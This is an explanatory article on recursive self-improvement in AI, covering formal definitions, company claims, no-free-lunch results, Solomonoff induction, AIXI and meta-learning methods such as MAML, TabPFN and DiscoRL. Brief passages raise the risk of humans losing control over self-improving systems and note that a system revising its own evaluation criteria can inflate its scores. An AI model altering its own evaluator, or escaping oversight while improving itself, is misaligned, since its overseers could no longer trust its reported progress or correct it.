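# Machines that improve their own learning across fields of knowledge, and why that aim worries people

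## What it means for a machine to improve its own learning

A self-improving learning system is a computer program that gets better at tasks through experience and also makes lasting changes to itself that raise its later performance. In the most ambitious version, a single program could take up any domain, meaning any field of tasks or knowledge with its own data and standard of success, such as chess, case law or protein chemistry, and would become a better learner as it went along. Researchers call the strongest form recursive self-improvement, or RSI. Leading AI companies now work towards it openly, but it worries many people, including some inside those companies. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warns that full RSI might increase the risk of humans losing control over AI systems.

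The idea is much older than the technology. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing, described a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good inferred that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought its designers would first need to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but did not explain how to make a machine improve itself. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a method in a diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). The thesis applied genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection, to itself, so that the programs doing the breeding also evolved.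 Schmidhuber (2017) claims this was the first concrete design of a recursively self-improving AI. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, popularized the term "recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky used "seed AI" to mean a first system just capable enough to produce a better version of itself, which then produces the next.

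### What can change in a learner

In 1997 the computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the standard definition of machine learning, which says that a program learns if experience improves its performance at some class of tasks, according to some measure. For a spam filter, the task is sorting messages, the measure might be the share of spam it catches, and the experience is a set of messages that people have already labelled. Someone has to choose the tasks and the measure before anyone can tell whether a program has improved. A filter that catches more spam every month but also throws away more legitimate mail is improving by one measure and getting worse by another.

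Learners can draw different conclusions from the same data. Given the numbers 1, 2, 4, one learner may predict 8 because it favours doubling, and another may predict 7 because it favours steps that grow by one. Both rules fit the data. A learner's inductive bias is the set of assumptions that make it prefer one explanation over others that fit the same data. Without any such assumptions, a learner could not generalise beyond the cases it had already seen.

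Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from October 2026, write the relation as a formula:

h = A(B, E)

E is the experience, B is the inductive bias, A is the learning process that combines them, and h is the learned policy, meaning how the system now responds to a task. Together they make up a learner. B includes how the learner gets its data, what objective its training pursues, which candidate policies it can consider, and which optimisation method searches among them. In conventional systems, people make these choices beforehand and don't change them while the program learns.

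With large language models, h and B are harder to tell apart because both can consist partly of plain English instructions. Pu and colleagues separate them by function. An instruction that tells a coding model to run the tests before it submits a patch (a proposed change to a program) belongs to h, along with the model's weights, memory and tools, because it governs how the model does its task. A rule for choosing which of the model's corrected attempts go into its next round of training belongs to B because it governs how the model learns.

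This gives "better at learning" a fairly exact meaning. For given tasks and a given measure, one bias is better than another if it yields a higher-scoring policy from the same experience and computing budget. The budget must be the same because many learners do better with more computing power, and a system that merely uses more of it has not become better at learning.

Something must also make the changes to B. Pu and colleagues call it the bias update function, U. For most of the field's history human researchers did this job. In RSI the system does it, and also revises U and uses the revised U in later rounds. With t numbering the rounds:

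hₜ₊₁ = A(Bₜ, hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

In the first line, the current bias B turns new experience into a new policy. In the second, the current update function U uses the bias, the new policy and feedback F to produce a new bias and a new update function. F covers both performance and earlier attempts at improvement. The process is recursive because U appears on both sides of the second line. Without this recursion, a designer who wanted to automate the improvement of B would need a fixed mechanism to improve it, another to improve that mechanism, and so on.

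The three symbols sort the familiar methods as follows.

| Approach | Policy h | Inductive bias B | Update function U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine learning, including learning by trial and reward | Changes | Fixed by people | None in the system |
| Meta-learning | Changes | Changes | Fixed procedure |
| Automated machine learning | Changes | Changes | Fixed search |
| Recursive self-improvement | Changes | Changes | Changes, and the new version makes later changes |

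Meta-learning is learning that changes how later learning happens. Model-agnostic meta-learning, a well-known example from 2017, trains the starting weights of a neural network so that the network can learn new tasks quickly. The starting weights are part of how the system learns, but the procedure that adjusts them stays as its designers wrote it. Automated machine learning automates a different part. A program such as Auto-sklearn (2015) searches through learning algorithms and their settings for a combination that suits the data, and its search procedure does not change either.

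Promptbreeder, a 2023 system, is harder to classify. It evolves both the prompts that a language model uses on its tasks and the "mutation prompts" that rewrite those task prompts. Pu and colleagues count this as a changing B under a fixed U, even though it looks recursive, because the procedure that alters the mutation prompts never changes. One could fairly object that the mutation prompts are themselves a tool for making improvements, and that Promptbreeder revises and reuses them. The answer depends on which layer one labels as the task policy, so Pu and colleagues insist on fixing the labels at the start and keeping to them. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Schmidhuber, goes further, since it may rewrite any part of its own software once it has proved the rewrite useful.

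*What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues, offers more concrete terms. It defines the "improver" as the machinery that proposes, tests, selects and applies changes to a system. To test changes, an improver needs an "evaluator", which scores candidate answers or changes. The evaluator can be a suite of software tests, a program that checks proofs, a second model acting as judge, or a person. In these terms, recursive self-improvement (RSI) is self-improvement in which the improver itself also changes, and the changed improver makes the later changes.

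Rising scores do not establish that a machine is improving its own learning. As Liu and colleagues point out, a system may produce better and better agents while its improver keeps using the same strategy. Showing recursion requires running the old and new improvers from the same starting point, with equal budgets, and seeing which produces better successors. The comparison also needs an evaluator that neither improver can alter. Pu and colleagues note that when a system revises its own evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect only a change in what the score measures.

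### One coding agent, three kinds of change

Pu and colleagues illustrate their definitions with three variants of a coding agent, an AI system that does programming work over many steps. In each variant, records of the agent's work and corrected solutions supply the experience, and test results supply the feedback. The objective, the standard for accepting a change and the resource budget come from outside and stay fixed. The differences between the variants are easier to see if one asks what would be lost by undoing the change in each.

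The first variant keeps submitting untested patches. It identifies this habit and drafts a new line for its own prompt, telling it to run the tests first. It then tries the new prompt on coding tasks held back for this purpose and keeps it if the results are good. Only h has changed. If somebody deletes the line, the old habit returns with the next task, though some by-products may survive, such as better records of the agent's work from the weeks when it ran its tests.

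The second variant starts from the same diagnosis but edits the prompt that selects its training examples. The edit raises the share of corrected examples that involve a missed test. Its U is crude at this stage, because it only counts failures and proposes a single new selection rule. A trial training run then shows what sort of policy the rule leads to. If the agent adopts the rule and trains with it, and somebody later restores the old one, the agent doesn't change immediately, because its weights still carry what it learned under the new rule. The next training run, however, draws on worse examples. Removing the new rule's effects altogether would require going back to older weights or retraining.

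In the third variant, the agent rewrites the procedure that revises its selection rules. The old procedure derived one proposal from failure counts, while the new one searches over several candidate rules. No single batch of coding tasks can test this change. The agent has to run whole trial cycles of improvement with the new procedure and compare the resulting policies under the same external standard and total budget. If the agent adopts the new procedure and somebody later removes it, the agent keeps its present policy and selection rule but loses the wider search. Its next selection rule will probably be worse than it would have been, and so will the policy it trains with that rule.

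The further a change is from the task, the later its effects appear, including harmful ones. A bad line in a prompt may show up within an afternoon's work, while a bad revision to U can go unnoticed until it has shaped a selection rule and that rule has shaped a training run.

The third variant is also unremarkable. It uses no new architecture or training method, and people still decide what counts as success. Even so, it meets the definition of RSI, which does not require the gains to be large or to accelerate.

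### Where the word is used loosely

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that its arithmetic is wrong, and the chatbot apologises and gives the right total. Journalists and researchers sometimes call this self-improvement. Researchers have also studied methods of this kind, such as Self-Refine, in which a model drafts an answer, then criticises and rewrites it several times. Liu and colleagues treat such work as refining an output, and hold that it does not lastingly improve the agent unless it also changes something reusable, such as the weights or a stored skill. Without such a change, the next user gets the same model, which can make the same mistake. Even the single answer may not improve, since models that correct themselves without outside evidence sometimes make their answers worse. If the operator saves the correction to a memory used in later conversations, or trains the model on it, something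 reusable has changed and the system has improved in a small way.

The case is harder when engineers use a model to write code for the next one. According to Anthropic, by May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that people have used each generation of models in this supporting role for years (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, ABC News, 2026). In the formulas, the code that runs a model's training is part of that model's B, so a model that writes such code helps change how its successor learns.

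But in this case U consists mostly of people, who decide what to try, judge the results and choose what to keep. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its researchers' coding agents produced. In over half the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a human had stepped in at least once. Without the agents, the researchers would still run the same loop by hand, more slowly.

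Whether this is *self*-improvement depends on what counts as the self, a question Salvaggio presses. If the self is only the model, then it is contributing parts to a different model under supervision. If it is the whole company, including people and software, then the company is certainly improving itself. Either boundary is acceptable, but a claim about RSI is very hard to check if it doesn't state which one it uses. The description of a model contributing parts under supervision also fits less well as models take over more of the stages. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a given task from a high-level prompt, still under human supervision.

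The companies define recursive self-improvement (RSI) differently. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) defines it as a situation "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI", and the company already sees early signs of it. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI's definition includes work by engineers using coding assistants, while Anthropic's excludes it. Three months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* described "full RSI" as something the company does not yet know how to reach safely, which is closer to Anthropic's usage. News coverage can be looser still. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) applies the term to models that "learn as they go", which in the formulas need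 be no more than an ordinary change in h.

Anthropic's definition also differs from the one from Pu and colleagues. Anthropic's depends on whether any human is still needed, while the survey's depends on which component changes and allows a person to keep approving every revision. The third variant of the modest coding agent would therefore meet the survey's definition but not Anthropic's. A system that designed its successor unaided would meet Anthropic's. It would probably meet the survey's too once the successor took over the designing, because the new model would then be the main working part of a new improver. In such a system, h and U overlap heavily because the same weights do the tasks and propose the improvements, so any training that changes one may change the other.

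### Whose goal it is

An AI with the goal of teaching itself may mean that a developer aims to build such a system, or that the system itself pursues learning as an objective. The public record is mostly about developers. OpenAI says that it aims to build an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision, and its job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* describes a team whose systems are meant to speed up the company's research and ultimately conduct it. In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, writes that OpenAI steers its research towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that greatly accelerating the research may not be the right thing for the field to do collectively.

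A model can do all of this without having its own improvement as an objective. The coding agent above aims to write programs that work, and it revises its training rules to do that better. To make learning itself the objective, designers might instead reward a program for how much its predictions improve, whatever the subject. Some cases fall in between. Anthropic gives each new Claude model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make that code run as fast as possible, with the correctness checks fixed in advance. Claude then pursues an improvement in how an AI system learns, but only because someone assigned it the task, and only until the test ends.

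The two meanings require different evidence. A developer's aim is visible in its plans, hiring and budget, and the people in charge can suspend it. OpenAI did something similar in the summer of 2026, when incidents involving its agents led it to pause one form of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Researchers have to infer an objective inside a trained system from the system's behaviour or internal workings, and halting a project does not remove the objective from a model that has already been trained.

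## Whether one learner can suit every field

A machine that could learn any field would need an inductive bias that worked in all of them, and in one sense no such bias exists. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, compared learning algorithms by their errors on cases outside the training data, because a program can get the training cases right by storing them. Loosely speaking, given any two algorithms, each makes fewer of these errors than the other on equally many possible problems. This is the no-free-lunch theorem, and people often cite it to argue that every field needs its own specially designed learner.

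### A case small enough to count

Suppose a learner must answer yes (1) or no (0) for each three-bit input, from 000 to 111. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions, each assigning an answer to all eight inputs. The learner sees the right answers for six inputs: 0 for 000, 001, 010 and 011, and 1 for 100 and 101. Only four of the 256 functions fit these answers, one for each way of answering the two unseen inputs, 110 and 111.

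Most people would guess that the answer is the first bit, and would say yes to both unseen inputs. That guess scores 100% under one of the four functions, 50% under two and 0% under the other, so it averages 50%. A learner that says no to both, or one that tosses a coin, also averages 50%. The same is true for any other six answers, so over all 256 functions every learner averages 50% on the inputs it has not seen.

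Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) describe the general case in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, with n inputs, k possible answers for each, and m inputs already seen. There are then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions that fit the data, and for any unseen input, an equal number of them give each answer.

The same count applies to whole problems. Suppose a machine has completely learned ten three-bit functions, all of them simple. If every series of functions is equally likely, the eleventh is still equally likely to be any of the 256. A machine that improves its own learning revises its bias in light of past problems, which helps only if later problems resemble earlier ones. Evolution faces the same difficulty. In a toy model by Ebtekar and colleagues, each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if it answers that day's question correctly. If the starting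 population contains all functions in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

### The premise that every function is equally likely

The 50% result depends on giving all 256 functions the same weight. With equal weights, the answers already seen carry no information about the others. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* that after 1,000 years of blue skies, equal weights would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one.

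The results change if the functions are weighted differently. Suppose a, b and c are the three bits, and each function is written as the shortest formula that uses "and", "or" and "not". If each function has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the number of symbols in its formula, ignoring brackets, the four remaining functions have very different weights.

| Formula | Answer for 110 | Answer for 111 | Length | Weight |
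|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| a and not b | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1/16 |
| a and (c or not b) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1/64 |
| a and not (b and c) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1/64 |

The weights are in the ratio 32 : 4 : 1 : 1. A learner that predicts yes for both unseen inputs now has an expected score of 33/38, or 87%, while one that predicts no for both has an expected score of 13%. Predicting yes for both is still wrong on both inputs if the true function is "a and not b", but that possibility has much less weight.

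Lattimore and Hutter note that unequal weights do not always help, since all algorithms still tie under some that have certain symmetries. The choice of training data matters too. In another of their examples, the inputs have four bits and the right answer is again the first bit. A learner that prefers simple functions and sees only the eight inputs that start with 0 will probably settle on "always 0" and get the other eight wrong. If it sees a random selection of inputs instead, it will very probably find the true rule.

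Wolpert, who proved the theorem, does not believe that all problems are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he weights them equally to show that an algorithm does well only so far as it matches the distribution of problems it meets. On this view, weights that favour short formulas do not refute the theorem, since they are themselves an assumption about the world. Cross-validation, which engineers often use to choose between algorithms, also rests on such an assumption. They hold back part of the data, train each algorithm on the rest and keep the one that does best on the part held back. Averaged over all functions, keeping the one that does *worst* works equally well. Wolpert observes that nobody has managed to state formally the assumption that justifies keeping the best.

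### Solomonoff induction

The formulas above cover only three-bit functions. In 1964 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff extended the idea to every pattern that a computer can produce. His method predicts the next symbol of a sequence, and since any data can be written as a string of bits, it applies in principle to any field.

The method starts from a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and gives each program p a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, written |p|. Each extra bit therefore halves the weight. It then discards every program whose output does not begin with the data seen so far, x. The remaining programs have a total weight of

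M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over programs p whose output begins with x

and they vote on the next symbol, a, in proportion to their weights:

M(a | x) = M(xa) / M(x)

Suppose only two programs remain, a 10-bit one that predicts 0 and a 12-bit one that predicts 1. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the method gives 0 a probability of 80%. If a 1 then appears, the method permanently eliminates the shorter program.

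This limits the number of errors. The weights of all programs add up to at most 1. Whenever the vote goes to the wrong bit, the programs that predicted it drop out, taking at least half of the voting weight with them. After e errors, at most 2^(−e) of the weight is left. The shortest program that produces the true sequence never drops out, and if it has K bits, its weight is 2^(−K), so e cannot exceed K. K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence. If a 1,000-bit program generates the sequence, the method makes at most 1,000 errors, however long the sequence runs, though the bound doesn't show when they will occur. If the source involves chance, errors are unavoidable, and a similar bound limits how much worse the method does than a predictor that uses the true probabilities.

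No computer can carry out the method, because there are infinitely many programs and no general procedure can determine whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce another symbol. No computable substitute can be fully universal. Sterkenburg (2026) gives a short proof in *Solomonoff induction*, building on an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can run the predictor and build a sequence by always adding a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. The sequence is therefore computable, yet the predictor never learns its pattern.

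This limit is in one way more serious than the no-free-lunch theorem, because it does not depend on averaging over patternless functions. Every learner that can run on a computer will fail on some perfectly regular sequence. But the program that generates that sequence contains a copy of the learner, so if the learner is large, the program could be far more complicated than the patterns people usually want to learn.

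### Levin search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a general method that can be run on problems whose answers a computer can check. It runs all programs in turn, gives each program of length L a 2^-L share of the time, and checks every output. If a program of length L solves the problem in t steps, the search succeeds after roughly 2^L × t steps, plus the time spent checking. The factor 2^L stays the same however large the problem becomes, so in theory the search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor.

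The constant is usually too large for the search to be practical. A program of 100 bits, about as much information as twelve typed characters, gives a factor of about 10³⁰. A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would have to search for about 40,000 years for each step that the right program takes. But a programming language in which the right program is 20 bits shorter would make the search about a million times faster. A bias learned from earlier problems can have this effect if those problems had parts in common with the new one.

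### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

In 2000, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff induction from prediction to action with AIXI, a theoretical agent. At each step, AIXI chooses an action, then receives an observation and a reward. Its hypotheses are programs that take its actions as input and return observations and rewards. It gives shorter programs more weight, as Solomonoff did, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less. Like Solomonoff induction, AIXI is incomputable.

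Both definitions depend on a reference machine, the computer used to measure program length. The choice of machine can reverse a prediction, as the three-bit example shows. Suppose the notation has no symbol for the first bit but has a symbol d for "the first two bits differ". The function "a and not b" then becomes "d and not b", which is still four symbols long. The function "a" becomes "(d or b) and not (d and b)", which takes eight. The same weighting rule now gives "a and not b" 16 times the weight of "a", and a learner that follows it predicts "no" for both unseen inputs.

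The choice of universal machine can do only limited harm to prediction. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so changing the machine raises the bound on errors by no more than a constant that depends on the translator's length. That constant matters little over very long sequences but can matter much more over short ones. Sterkenburg notes that on any particular sequence, the probabilities from two machines can differ by any factor.

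AIXI has no such protection, as Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. For any computable policy, such as "always do nothing", there is an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives this environment most of the weight, say ten elevenths. Rewards run from 0 to 1, so departing from the policy is worth at most one eleventh, about 0.09. If the agent can expect more than 0.1 from doing nothing, it does nothing. It never finds out that it could depart without this penalty, because the penalizing environment and the normal one look identical while it follows the policy.

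The policy can be very bad. If the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, such a machine can hold it to a policy that gets only every third bit right, while coin tossing would get half. The choice of reference machine also affects a measure of intelligence that Hutter had proposed with Shane Legg, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by simplicity. With a suitable reference machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a weighting that stops a computable, resource-limited version of AIXI from acting at all.

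No one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so it is hard to rule out the perverse machine on the grounds that nobody would choose it. Leike and Hutter agree that it is unnatural. Requiring short translators to and from some ordinary machine does not obviously help. In the example above, the perverse machine needs only four extra bits to run programs for the ordinary one, and the translator in the other direction can be short if the policy is simple. Someone also still has to choose the ordinary machine.

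Another remedy is to make the agent explore. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current weight, and acts as if it were true. Rewarding an agent for gaining knowledge also encourages exploration. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent called BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. But to achieve this, BayesExp must try actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where every action is optimal because none makes any difference. The problem is less severe in some settings. For example, an agent that cares only about the next reward succeeds at predicting sequences, because threats about the future do not affect its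 choice.

For prediction, Ebtekar and colleagues instead give the reference machine access to everything the learner already has, such as its files, its software and a copy of the web. A short program can then fetch a better-suited language if one exists there. They prove that, apart from a constant, another predictor can beat this version of Solomonoff induction only to the extent that its code contains information about the data that the learner lacks. This makes the choice of machine much less arbitrary, but the theorem covers only prediction, so it does not solve the problem for AIXI's actions.

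### What neural networks prefer

The theory leaves open whether real fields share enough structure for one practical learner to exploit. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for evidence of such shared structure. They took tables of data from unrelated fields, including advertisement clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small picture with one pixel per column. They then trained networks designed for photographs on these pictures. The networks predicted well on new cases, even though the pictures had none of the spatial structure that such networks exploit. A mathematical bound based on how far the trained networks could be compressed came close to their actual error rates, so a preference for simple solutions could explain most of the success.

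Goldblum and colleagues also tested language models on number sequences produced by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. GPT-3, a model from 2020, assigned exponentially lower probability to sequences with longer formulas, much as Solomonoff's weighting does, and its larger versions showed this most strongly. Some of this preference for simplicity exists before training, since GPT-2 models with random weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones.

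These results are evidence against the claim that each field needs its own learner. They do not show that one learner is best everywhere, since a network can predict airline delays well and still do worse than a method designed for that task. The tables also came from fields where people thought it worth collecting data and making predictions, which probably favours fields with regularities to find. Goldblum and colleagues themselves note that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, use a limited amount of computation on each input and fail on some simple problems with nested structure. Transformers can do more computation by writing out intermediate steps, and Ebtekar and colleagues cite work suggesting that this brings them closer to universal computers.

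Later studies have looked for the source of the preference. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 experiment, similar to the three-bit example, in which Mingard and colleagues repeatedly gave a network random weights and recorded which yes-or-no function it computed. Functions that a standard compression program could describe briefly came up exponentially more often. Training may add to the effect. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already acts as a strong preference for algorithmic simplicity.

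Researchers dispute how much Solomonoff's theory explains here. Ebtekar and colleagues think that frontier AI systems roughly approximate his method, though they describe the evidence as preliminary. Sterkenburg objects that any computable predictor approximates the method for some reference machine, so the description rules nothing out. He would rather researchers asked which regularities a network favours and where that preference fails. His objection is hard to answer unless the reference machine is specified. Whether or not the theory explains it, experiments show that ordinary networks are biased towards certain simple patterns, and that this bias is useful in fields their designers did not have in mind.

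### What "general" can mean

Much of a knowledge base may have no pattern to learn. A program can store a telephone directory, but it cannot work out the numbers missing from it, however well it learns. No-free-lunch results are about predicting such missing entries. The claim that a machine "adapts to any knowledge base" is therefore plausible for storing and looking up facts, but false for predicting missing ones, unless the field has regularities that suit the learner's bias.

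A general learner does well across the fields with regular patterns that people encounter, using a finite amount of data and computation. That amount varies by field, because a more complicated source can require more examples, and a pattern that takes a long program to express can be very hard to find. The learner may also get part of its bias from outside. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) point out that many standard algorithms take a model of the problem as an input alongside the data. Such an algorithm can be the same in medicine and in law, while the assumptions that make it work differ.

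The no-free-lunch theorem applies equally to people, who also learn only because the world happens to suit their biases. It therefore gives no reason to think that a single machine could not outdo people in every field they work in.

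## How learning in one field carries over to another

A learner can acquire its bias from earlier problems that resemble the new one, and Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, worked out how many such problems it needs. In this model, ordinary learning means choosing one rule from a set of candidates, and that set is the learner's bias. A small, well-chosen set lets the learner succeed with few examples, but if the set contains no good rule, more data will not help. Baxter gives the learner a family of such sets and lets it choose among them by looking at many tasks.

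The tasks are drawn from a probability distribution, which Baxter calls an environment. The learner sees some examples of each of several tasks, then picks the set of rules that makes the fewest errors on average when the best rule in the set is used for each task. In handwriting recognition, for example, telling A from all other characters is one task and telling B from the rest is another. Given enough of these tasks, a learner can discover that correcting small rotations helps with every character. In a 1998 experiment that Baxter describes, a program learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it, unchanged, to learn 2,600 others.

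Baxter also studied neural networks that learn a shared set of features, or internal descriptions of the input. The number of examples they need for each task grows in proportion to

a + b/n

Here a reflects the number of examples a task would need if the right features were already known, and b measures the complexity of the possible features. If a is 50, b is 1,000 and constant factors are ignored, a learner with one task needs 1,050 examples. With 10 tasks it needs 150 for each, and with 100 tasks it needs only 60 for each. The total still rises, from 1,050 to 6,000, but examples from early tasks reduce the number needed for later ones. The guarantee for new tasks also requires a number of training tasks that grows in proportion to b.

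That guarantee covers only the average error across tasks from the environment. If the average error is 5%, at most a tenth of the tasks can have an error of 50% or more, but the learner may still be given one of them. The guarantee doesn't cover tasks from outside the environment. A program that straightens every image before examining it will do well on new letters, but it can never learn to tell whether a picture is hanging crooked, because straightening removes the evidence. A program without this bias could learn that easily.

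Learning in one field can carry over to another as knowledge or as an ability to learn. A Spanish speaker who takes up Italian already recognises many of the words. Someone who has learned five unrelated languages may know no Hungarian and still learn it faster than a beginner would. Researchers can separate the two effects by comparing an experienced learner with a novice before either has seen any examples from the new field, and again after both have seen the same number. A head start suggests that knowledge carried over, while faster improvement suggests that the ability to learn did. The two overlap, since knowing what kind of task to expect is itself a sort of knowledge.

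### A learned starting point

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), introduced by Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine in 2017, uses gradient descent to find a network's starting weights. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to the slope. MAML does this at two levels. An inner step adapts the weights to one task, and an outer step changes the starting weights so that the inner steps work better.

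A network with a single weight, w, can show how this works. Task A has the loss w², so its ideal weight is 0. Task B has a steeper loss, 4(w − 10)², and its ideal weight is 10. Both levels multiply the slope by 0.1 to get the step size, and w starts at 5.

- **Inner step, task A.** The slope is 2 × 5 = 10, so w moves from 5 to 4, and the loss is then 16.
- **Inner step, task B.** The slope is 8 × (5 − 10) = −40, so w moves from 5 to 9, and the loss is then 4.
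- **Outer step.** For any starting value w, the two losses after the inner steps add up to 0.64w² + 0.16(w − 10)². At w = 5 this total is 20 and its slope is 6.4 − 1.6 = 4.8, so the starting value moves from 5 to 4.52.

The inner steps from 4.52 leave a total loss of about 17.9 instead of 20. Repeating the outer step brings the starting value to 2. Ordinary training on both tasks together would minimise the loss without any inner step and settle on 8.

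| Starting value | Total loss before the inner step | Total loss after it |
|---|---|---|
| 8, from ordinary joint training | 80 | 41.6 |
| 2, from MAML | 260 | 12.8 |

In this example, MAML's starting value carries over the ability to learn but gives up immediate performance: before any learning, it does much worse on the two tasks combined. It is still the better place to learn from because task B is steep, so one step covers most of the distance to its ideal weight, while task A needs a starting value close to its own. The benefit depends on the new task. If the new task's ideal weight were 100, starting from 2 would be slightly worse than starting from 8.

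### Learning without changing the weights

A person can show a language model a few words in a made-up code and ask it to encode another. If the model works out the code, it has learned something without any change to its weights. The examples affect the answer only because they are in the model's context, the text it is processing. This is called in-context learning, and it lasts only while the examples stay in the context.

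Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, built a network called TabPFN that learns from tables in this way. They trained it entirely on artificial tables, about 100 million of them. To make each table, a program drew a random causal graph, in which some quantities influence others, and fed random noise into it. Each link transformed the values passing through it, for example with a small neural network or a decision tree, and added more noise. The program then picked some points in the graph as columns and one as the target. It hid some of the target values in each table, and the network learned to fill them in. Some tables also had gaps elsewhere, so the network learned to cope with missing data.

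Training TabPFN took two weeks on eight graphics cards, after which its weights stayed fixed. A user can now give it a table of patients, some with a diagnosis and some without, and it predicts the missing diagnoses in a single pass.

Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 29 real tables where the task was to predict a category and 28 where it was to predict a number, each with up to 10,000 rows. They scored methods on a scale that gives 1 to the best method on each table and 0 to the worst. On the first group, TabPFN scored 0.939 with default settings, against 0.752 for CatBoost, the strongest rival. When both had up to four hours of tuning, the scores were 0.952 and 0.822. These scores show how consistently TabPFN came near the top, but little about how much more accurate it was. CatBoost still won on some tables. The advantage may also depend on the field, since *Established machine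 learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) found that older methods did as well as models of this type on medical data.

TabPFN's training data contained no facts about medicine or any other real field, so it carried over an ability to learn. Its inductive bias came from the program that generated its artificial training tables. Hollmann and colleagues describe the network as approximating the predictions that follow from that program's mix of tables, much as Solomonoff's method follows from a preference for short programs. Strictly speaking, real tables come from outside this environment, so Baxter's guarantee does not cover them, but the results suggest that the artificial tables were varied enough to resemble many real ones. TabPFN does not improve with use, because nothing it learns from a table stays in its weights.

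### A learned learning rule

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and reward. An update rule determines how its experience changes its weights, and experts have traditionally designed these rules by hand. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), a summary of their paper in *Nature*, describes how Google DeepMind automated this design. Their rule, DiscoRL, is a neural network that takes in an agent's predictions and rewards and defines the loss that the agent is trained to reduce.

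This network starts with random weights, so the rule is useless at first. A large population of agents trains with it, each in its own game. The system estimates how changes to the rule would have affected the agents' performance, adjusts the rule accordingly, and repeats the process. As in MAML, there are two levels, but here the outer level changes the rule for learning rather than the starting weights. The designers assigned no meaning to some of the agents' predictions, but the rule came to use them, and some turned out to anticipate large rewards.

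Oh and colleagues trained the first version, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. They tested it, without further adjustment, on ProcGen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, and on DMLab-30, a set of three-dimensional tasks. They then added both sets to the training games to produce Disco103. Finally, they tested both versions on three environments that had not been used to train either one: the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across the benchmarks, DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods. It also improved with the number and variety of training games, as one would expect from Baxter's model.

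This is a clearer case of learning to learn than a language model that does well in a new subject, because each test began with a new agent that had no experience of any game, so only the rule carried over. But the rule, Disco57, needed about 34 billion steps of play to reach its best form, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a much smaller project that follows the same procedure on randomly generated environments. DiscoRL is meta-learning and not recursive self-improvement, because the procedure that discovers the rule stays as its designers wrote it.

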